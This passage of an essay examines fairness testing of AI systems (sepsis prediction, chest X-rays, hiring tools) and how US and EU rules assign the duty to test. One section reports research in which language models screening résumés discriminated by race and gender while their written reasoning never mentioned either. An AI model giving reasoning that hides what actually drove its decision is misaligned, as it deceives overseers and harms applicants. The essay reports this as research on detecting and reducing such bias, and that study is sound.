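Hospitals could have found this failure by running the model on their own past patients and counting its errors. They didn't need a disaggregated evaluation, because the failure wasn't confined to one group. The result would still depend on what counts as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to matter to patients or hospitals.

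In a later test, the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The original model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected doctors' existing suspicions. This would raise its score on an ordinary held-out test with complete records, because those records also include the antibiotic orders.

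Wong and colleagues found that the second version scored between 82% and 92% across 227,091 visits at four health systems, while the original scored between 65% and 84% on the same patients. But hospitals still can't rely on one another's results, because to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct.

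The score also depends on what testers count as a case. The figures of 82% to 92% come from counting each hospital visit as one case. When the researchers instead judged each prediction, made every 15 minutes, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the range fell to 75–86%.

In their check by age, sex, race and ethnicity, the model did not do notably better or worse for any group than the group's sepsis rate would suggest. This result is reassuring about large gaps in large groups, but less so about groups as small as MetroHealth's Asian patients.

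In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version. Hospitals that adopted it in 2018 could say they had trusted the developer's test. But by 2025 the Michigan results had been public for four years, and a hospital could repeat the check on its own records.

### Gaps that even a correct model can have

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups if the groups differ. A gap between groups therefore doesn't always mean that someone built the model badly.

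Suppose that, in every patient group, the best possible model for diagnosing a disease errs on 10% of cases with clear symptoms and 40% of cases with vague ones.

| | Clear symptoms | Vague symptoms | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 34% |

The model treats any two patients with the same symptoms alike, yet its error rate is more than twice as high in the second group. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the results so that both groups have the same mix of symptoms. If the gap in error rates then disappears, the difference in symptoms between the groups explains it.

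In census survey data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its insurance predictions for nearly every group, which means the other inputs lacked some information relevant to enrolment.

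A gap can be unacceptable even when it has been explained. A carelessly built model might do badly on vague symptoms only because its developers collected few such cases. Reweighting would make that gap disappear too, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, even though more data could have improved the model. And even if no better model is possible, a 34% error rate may be too high to use the model on the second group.

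Unrepresentative data cause the opposite problem, because a test can show that a model performs equally well for two groups when it does not. Suppose 20% of people in each group are ill, but sick members of the second group are half as likely to see a doctor and enter the records. For every 1,000 people in that group, the records contain 800 healthy people and 100 sick ones, an illness rate of 11%. A model trained on these records will put the group's average risk at 11%. It will look accurate for both groups when tested on more of the same records. Developers can discover the mistake only by learning how people entered the records.

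### Fairness at a new hospital

Developers can close a gap in error rates between groups at one hospital and still find one at another. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays with six training methods, some designed to reduce differences between groups. With ordinary training, error rates for the youngest and oldest adults differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The methods designed to reduce differences could close such gaps for Boston patients with little loss of overall accuracy.

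The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness in Boston was a less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. In half of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, a small gap in Boston was weak or misleading evidence of fairness elsewhere. In five, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three the correlation was positive but weak.

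A model trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays had almost no gap between men and women there. On Boston patients, it wrongly declared sick women healthy more often than sick men, by 3.2 percentage points. It performed worse for both sexes in Boston, but the decline was much larger for women.

*Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* describes a similar problem in predicting deaths in US intensive-care units. When researchers moved models between hospitals, fairness between racial groups changed in a different pattern from accuracy. A hospital that checks only a model's accuracy on its own patients could therefore miss a new gap between racial groups.

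Testing a model at the hospital where it was developed can still help if developers check how much information its internal workings contain about a patient's age, sex or race. Yang and colleagues found that models with less of this information tended to be fairer at new hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest performance gap between groups at the original hospital. Having less of it isn't always better, because some diseases depend on sex and a model needs to take that into account.

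### Language models in hiring

Small changes in how people use a system can undo a repair even when the system stays the same. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. They varied the names on 111 real résumés so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or white applicant, or a man or a woman. Each request included one of four warnings against discrimination.

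In a simple version of the test, the warnings worked, and interview rates hardly differed by race. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With the same warnings, gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared in three leading commercial models, and the gap in one openly available model reached 11 points. These gaps favoured Black applicants over white applicants, and smaller gaps usually favoured women over men. A developer who checked only for discrimination against Black applicants or women would have missed these gaps.

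Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before deciding removed the racial gap. The gap came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the written reasons didn't help to detect it. In one model, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed the decision on 63 résumés, but the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

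When résumés had no names, the models still favoured applicants who listed a historically Black college over those who listed a mostly white one of similar standing. Something else about the colleges may have mattered. But a method for removing racial information from the models reduced this gap too, which suggests race was at least part of the reason.

That method changes the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. The researchers compared the numbers inside the model when it processed texts about people of different races or genders, and found the direction in which those numbers differed. When the model was in use, they moved the numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, usually below 1. The model's score on a general knowledge test dropped by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

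Companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, so the figures may not describe current hiring tools. The realistic test also left out some material that real employers use, such as detailed job descriptions. But whatever the exact figures, a developer who had run only the simple test would have believed the problem was solved, even though adding a careers page brought it back. A reasonable test of a hiring tool therefore has to include the instructions and company material that employers will give it.

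### Passing a known test

Another weakness of a well-known test is that companies can design products just to pass it. In *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, Luu compares software with cars. Luu had looked at how cars performed in crash tests their makers hadn't prepared for, and concluded that only Volvo was designing for actual crashes, while the other makers were designing to score well on the public tests. Volvo is also an example of Luu's point that careful companies lose business, since it had to move into luxury cars to survive.

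A test is weaker evidence of safety when makers know it in advance. Suppose half of all products are safe, and a safe product passes a given test 95% of the time. If makers don't know the test, perhaps only 20% of unsafe products pass, so a product that passes has an 83% chance of being safe. If makers know the test and prepare for it, perhaps 80% of unsafe products pass, and the chance falls to 54%, barely above the 50% chance for any product before testing.

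If a company knows that fairness auditors will compare men with women and Black people with white people, it can close those gaps and leave others untouched. Closing them still helps people in the tested groups, as the repairs after *Gender Shades* showed. But passing the audit is weak evidence that the product works for groups the auditors don't check, or in conditions they don't reproduce. A company that wants to know whether its product works has to keep some tests hidden from its own engineers.

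### Cheap tests, expensive tests and real use

These cases differ in how hard it would have been to find the failure beforehand.

| How someone could find it | Failures |
|---|---|
| A cheap test | A photo editor that often turns Asian faces white; face-analysis software that misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women; a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases at a hospital with its own records |
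| An expensive test | A small gap, or a gap in a rare combination of attributes; a retina model that becomes unreliable with a new camera; an X-ray model that becomes unfair at a distant hospital |
| Only real use | Judges who follow risk scores more closely in some counties than in others; a change in the population after release |

Failures in the hiring models are moderately hard to test for. Adding one company's careers page to the test takes almost no effort, but covering every combination of employer, job and instructions would be impossible.

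If a system can harm people, its developer is usually negligent to miss a failure that a cheap test would have found. If the test is expensive, whether skipping it is negligent depends largely on the stakes. It would be unreasonable to expect the maker of a photo app to recruit 2,300 people from each of dozens of groups, but less unreasonable to expect nearly that many from a company whose software screens millions of patients. If only real use could have revealed the failure, the developer may be blameless for the first harm.

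How hard it is to test a model also depends on who holds the data. Epic would have needed records from hundreds of hospitals to check its sepsis model everywhere, while each hospital already had its own patients' records. An X-ray company in Boston can't easily find out how well its model works on women in Hanoi, but a hospital in Hanoi can run the model on last year's images before the model influences any diagnosis.

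## Who has to test, and for what

If nobody has a duty to test a model on a particular group, the company that built it and the organisation that uses it can each leave the testing to the other. The three positions in this debate assign that duty to different people, and so do the laws in force or about to take effect.

### One hiring tool under three allocations

Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job applications, and a hotel chain uses it to decide which would-be receptionists to interview. The vendor trained it on the chain's staff records. The chain chose what the software should predict, which was whether a new employee would still be there after a year. These are one year's applicants:

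| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Invited to interview | 300 (50%) | 180 (45%) |
| Would do the job well | 300 | 200 |
| Would do the job well and invited | 240 | 100 |
| Capable applicants missed | 20% | 50% |

On the technical-competence view, the vendor has to show that its software works for every group it is sold for. The vendor advertises a way to find good receptionists, so it has to count how many good receptionists the software rejects, separately for men and women. The software invites 50% of capable women and 40% of other women, so it misses half of the capable women and barely distinguishes them from the rest. The vendor is responsible for this failure, whatever it intended.

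That test takes some effort because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. The vendor could ask a few customers to ignore the scores when hiring for some months, then see how the people they hire perform. Scoring existing employees would be easier, but it leaves out everyone the customers turned down.

On the specification-and-data view, it also matters where the gap came from. Suppose the chain often changes shifts at a day's notice, and employees who look after children, most of them women, tend to leave. The software learned to predict who leaves, and it may do that equally well for both sexes. If so, the vendor will find nothing wrong when it tests the software against that target, just as a test against cost found nothing wrong with the hospital algorithm. Each party is responsible for the part it chose. The chain set the target and supplied the records, so it has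 to check that staying a year is a fair measure of good work. The vendor has to check the training and ask what the target is for. If a second chain with steadier shifts buys the same software, it has chosen a new population and has to test the software on those employees.

On the social-bias view, the two companies shouldn't decide alone what to test. A receptionist who had quit over the shifts could have identified the problem in a short interview. An outside auditor could then compare applicants who care for children with those who don't, which neither company had thought to do. The auditor and the staff might also object that the chain was penalizing applicants for a pattern of quitting that its own shifts had caused. The chain would be responsible for the shifts as well as the software, and whoever planned the audit would be responsible for any group it left out.

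### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates a figure for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

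If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

The hotel chain's software would do well on the audit, with an impact ratio for women of 45% ÷ 50%, or 0.9. The city sets no pass mark, but under the four-fifths rule, US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The audit would therefore show no sign of a problem, even though the software misses half of the capable women. Software that picked names at random would do even better, with a ratio close to 1.

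Raji and colleagues had already made this criticism of hiring audits in general. They wrote in 2022 that such audits concentrate on the four-fifths rule and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product, and so assume that the tool predicts something. They are right that a selection-rate audit can't show that a tool works. But selection rates are practical because an auditor can calculate them from the full applicant pool, including people the employer rejected, without knowing who would have done the job well. A very low ratio between groups' rates is a good reason to look further.

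The law follows the social-bias view in using an outside auditor and making the results public, but it gives applicants no say in what to measure. It doesn't require figures for age or disability, and auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Few employers have published the documents the law requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for them at 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law or has nothing to audit.

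A later official review points more clearly to weak enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. Applicants can rarely tell that a tool rejected them, let alone that it rejected others like them, so a department that waits for complaints will receive few.

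### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has no general rule about testing AI. It has instead brought cases against individual companies, and in two of them it placed the duty to test on different parties.

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Much of the complaint concerned missing checks. The commission alleged that Rite Aid introduced the system without testing its accuracy or asking whether the vendor had, even though one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. It also alleged that Rite Aid used poor-quality pictures and didn't keep track of false matches. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

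The commission relied on its power over unfair practices, which doesn't require proof of intent. It acted against Rite Aid, which deployed the software, not the companies that supplied it. This fits the specification-and-data view, because Rite Aid had chosen the shops, the pictures and the people to search for, and could have measured the false matches in its own shops.

A year later the FTC acted against a seller, IntelliVision, which had advertised its face-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias and trained on millions of faces. According to the commission, the company had pictures of only about 100,000 people and no adequate evidence for its claims about bias. Tests by NIST had found that the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. Under the settlement, IntelliVision may not make claims about its software's accuracy for different groups unless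 competent and reliable testing supports them.

This rule applies the technical-competence view only to companies that make a claim about bias. A seller who makes no such claim needs no evidence under the rule, and might stay silent to avoid an expensive test. The commission brought both cases before the administration changed in January 2025, so they are weak evidence of what it would do now.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

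A maker of medical devices can't avoid testing by saying nothing about its product, because the FDA reviews most devices that carry any real risk before they go on sale. Raji and colleagues single out the agency's guidelines on medical AI as an exception to the usual assumption that products work.

But even a duty to test before sale may require too little. The FDA's 2013 guidance on pulse oximeters recommended trying a device on at least 10 people, including two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Devices could meet that standard and still mislead doctors. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and other outside researchers used ordinary records from a Michigan hospital to compare oximeter readings with blood tests from the same patients. When the oximeter showed an acceptable 92% to 96%, the blood test showed dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of readings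 from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

The draft guidance of January 2025 raises the minimum to 150 people and asks manufacturers to grade skin tone with a standard colour scale and an instrument. This is the clearest official version of the technical-competence view. But the agency didn't identify the shortcoming by itself, and its guidance is not binding. The draft also excludes oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, so a runner with dark skin may rely on a device that no one had to test on dark skin.

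### The EU's rules on data and accuracy

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. The developer, which the act calls the provider, will have to do several things:

- use training and test data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system is for
- look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions
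- describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups

The employer will have to monitor the system in use and make sure that any input data under the employer's control are relevant and representative.

The rules on data follow the specification-and-data view, and the rules on accuracy follow the technical-competence view. The social-bias view has less influence. The act requires some deployers, mainly public bodies, lenders and insurers, to assess which groups a system might harm before they use it, but ordinary private employers don't have to. A provider of hiring software can also certify its own compliance without review by an outside body.

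"Sufficiently representative" and "appropriate" leave open how large a gap is acceptable. The technical standards that are supposed to fill in the details are late. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to give its standards committee time to finish. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. A table by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, shows the deadline for stand-alone systems, including employment screening, moving from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. So as of December 2026, these rules don't yet require any vendor of hiring software to look for a gap.

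One of the amendments may help vendors that want to test for bias anyway. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. A vendor can't count errors by ethnicity without some information about people's ethnicity, and European data protection law tightly restricts its use.

### Colorado drops the duty to look

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on discrimination by AI in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, and deployers to carry out regular impact assessments. The state postponed the law, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and it covers decisions made from 1 January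 2027.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not require developers or deployers to test for bias. A developer has to tell deployers about intended uses, the kinds of training data and "known limitations". A deployer has to tell people that it uses a system covered by the act, explain the system's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change in the law as a shift of attention from the technology to its effects, but on testing it is a retreat.

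The act requires developers to disclose only "known" limitations. A developer that has never compared its model's performance on men and women has no known gap to disclose, which gives it an incentive not to test. The act sets a stricter standard for updates, using the language of negligence. Developers must give notice of updates that they know "or reasonably should know" are likely to affect performance.

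Human review won't fill this gap either. A reviewer at the hotel chain might correct one woman's rejection, but would need the figures for all 1,000 applicants to see that the software misses half of the capable women.

The act does more to settle who is liable for a gap afterwards. If an applicant sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, the court must decide how much the developer and the deployer were each at fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, marketed or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. These rules put the specification-and-data view into law, and a court might well count a failure to test against a company. Complying with the act is no defence. But an applicant must first suspect discrimination and bring a case.

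Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Draft rules from October 2026 make intention relevant again. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the state's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least a year's delay or a grace period. The privacy group EPIC also complained that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. For an applicant, the promise means that the attorney general is unlikely to act soon against a company that broke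 the rules but meant well.

California will apply its own rules from the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business that lets software make important decisions must offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. Neither is required for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This gives employers a reason to test both whether a tool works and whether it is fair, which is what Raji and colleagues found missing from hiring audits. That reason is weaker because the rules cover only software that decides without human involvement, so an employer can avoid them by having a trained person with real authority consider each score.

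### Whether a vendor answers for its customers' hiring

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for jobs at many companies that used screening software from Workday. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

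US employment law was written for employers, employment agencies and their agents, and a software company is not obviously any of these. In the July 2024 ruling that let the disparate-impact claims continue, the judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent. If Mobley's account is right, employers had given Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which their own staff used to do. The judge contrasted this with an employer sorting applicants in a spreadsheet, where the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision.

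The distinction is sensible, but many products fall in between. In the hotel example, the vendor trained the software and the chain chose the target. The more a customer specifies, the more the software resembles a spreadsheet, and the easier it is for the vendor to say that the customer decided. But making only employers liable would be worse for applicants. Someone rejected by 100 employers would need 100 lawsuits, each about a few applicants, while the vendor held the records that could show a pattern.

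In May 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 and over across the country join the age claim. In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss the discrimination claims that Workday had challenged (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. The judge called this position "odd" for a Californian company, since it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

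These rulings have already made it riskier for a vendor to leave testing to its customers, although none of them decides whether the software discriminates. The age claim also shows that a lawsuit can cover bias that an audit may not test for, because New York's law doesn't require anyone to compare applicants by age.

### How teams find gaps in practice

For a 2019 paper on fairness in industry, Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who work on machine-learning products. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, quote some of them to show that teams often discover gaps only after release. A software engineer working on image classification said you release the model and learn of a problem "if someone raises hell online". A technical director said the groups worth checking depend on the product.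 For software that grades essays, whether the writer is a native speaker may matter more than their race or sex.

Researchers mostly check the usual groups anyway. Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI and counted the kinds of groups that each one compared:

| Kind of group | Studies |
|---|---|
| Demographic, such as sex, race or age | 66 (90%) |
| Socioeconomic, such as insurance or income | 14 (19%) |
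| Clinical, such as other illnesses | 10 (14%) |
| Technical or institutional, such as type of scanner | 4 (5%) |

The researchers then tried the method that the social-bias view recommends. At Stanford's hospitals, they asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools that the hospitals were considering: one to reduce unnecessary blood tests, one to detect a rare heart condition, and one to predict which patients would soon be back in hospital. A typical question was whether any patients or clinicians were more likely than others to be harmed. The answers pointed to 11 groups at risk. The researchers classed most of these groups as socioeconomic or clinical, so an audit by sex and race would have missed them.

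This is decent evidence that people close to a system can suggest groups that its developers would overlook. However, it comes from one institution, and interviews can only identify groups that the tool might fail. Someone still has to test the tool on the 11 groups to measure its error rates.

Knowing about a problem doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed either. *A discussion of discussions on AI bias* gives the example of Google Maps, which for years underestimated travel times for trips that began at the start of rush hour, because it relied on current traffic. Many Google employees drive to work and could have noticed. Luu concludes that having staff who would notice a problem makes little difference if the company has no process for fixing it. An outside panel also makes little difference if the company consults it and then ignores its advice.

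### Why buyers don't make up for missing rules

Buyers could in theory supply the pressure that the law doesn't by refusing untested products. Luu doubts they will, because they reward speed and features over quality. Intel once put much more work into checking its chips than its competitors AMD and ARM, and its chips had fewer serious bugs. When those competitors began to threaten its sales, Intel cut back on checking to work faster. By Luu's account, its chips are now almost as faulty as AMD's.

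The obstacle isn't always technical, either. Luu has taught programmers to write tools that test software with random inputs. This takes 30 minutes to an hour, and the programmers then find important bugs much faster. Most companies still don't use such tools. They can usually shift the harm from bugs onto customers who don't fully understand what is happening, so Luu expects little more testing unless regulation changes. Luu has no firm opinion on whether bias in machine-learning models would be as easy to test for.

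Luu's evidence is a set of examples from one programmer's experience, and there are counterexamples. The companies named in the 2018 audit of face-analysis software cut their errors within months, though no law required it. But they did this after outsiders had tested the software and published the results. Hiring software is a harder case because the people it fails aren't the customers. The hotel chain that pays for the software loses 100 capable women a year but never learns that they were capable. The women know their own abilities, but they have no contract with the vendor and no way to compare their experiences with each other.

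### Gaps that nobody has to look for

Each way of assigning responsibility for testing leaves gaps. If only the vendor has to test, it will test the groups it has thought of, against the target it was given. Sharing the duty brings in the company that chose the target, but then each company can assume the other has done the testing. Affected people and outside auditors can point out groups that both companies missed, as long as someone invites them, gives them data and has to act on what they find. People with no organisation to represent them may not be invited.

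The actual rules leave gaps of their own:

| Rules | Who has to test | What nobody has to test |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, in force | An independent auditor | Age, disability, and whether the tool predicts good work |
| FTC cases | Sellers that make claims; deployers whose use could injure people | Products whose sellers promise nothing, until somebody is harmed |
| FDA draft guidance | The manufacturer | Oximeters for sport and wellness |
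| EU, from December 2027 for hiring | The provider, with monitoring by the employer | Until then, anything |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Nobody | Any gap the developer doesn't already know about |

A default rule could cover some of the gaps between them. The deployer is the most natural candidate for the duty because it decides to use the system on people, can see what happens to them and can stop using it, all of which Rite Aid could have done.

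For small groups, however, a deployer can't test alone. If 3% of the hotel chain's applicants are over 60, it sees 30 of them a year, too few to detect anything but a very large gap. A vendor with 200 customers of that size would have 6,000, but only the hotels know which of the people they hired turned out to be good receptionists. To find the gap, the hotels have to share their results and the vendor has to combine them. None of the rules in the table clearly requires both.
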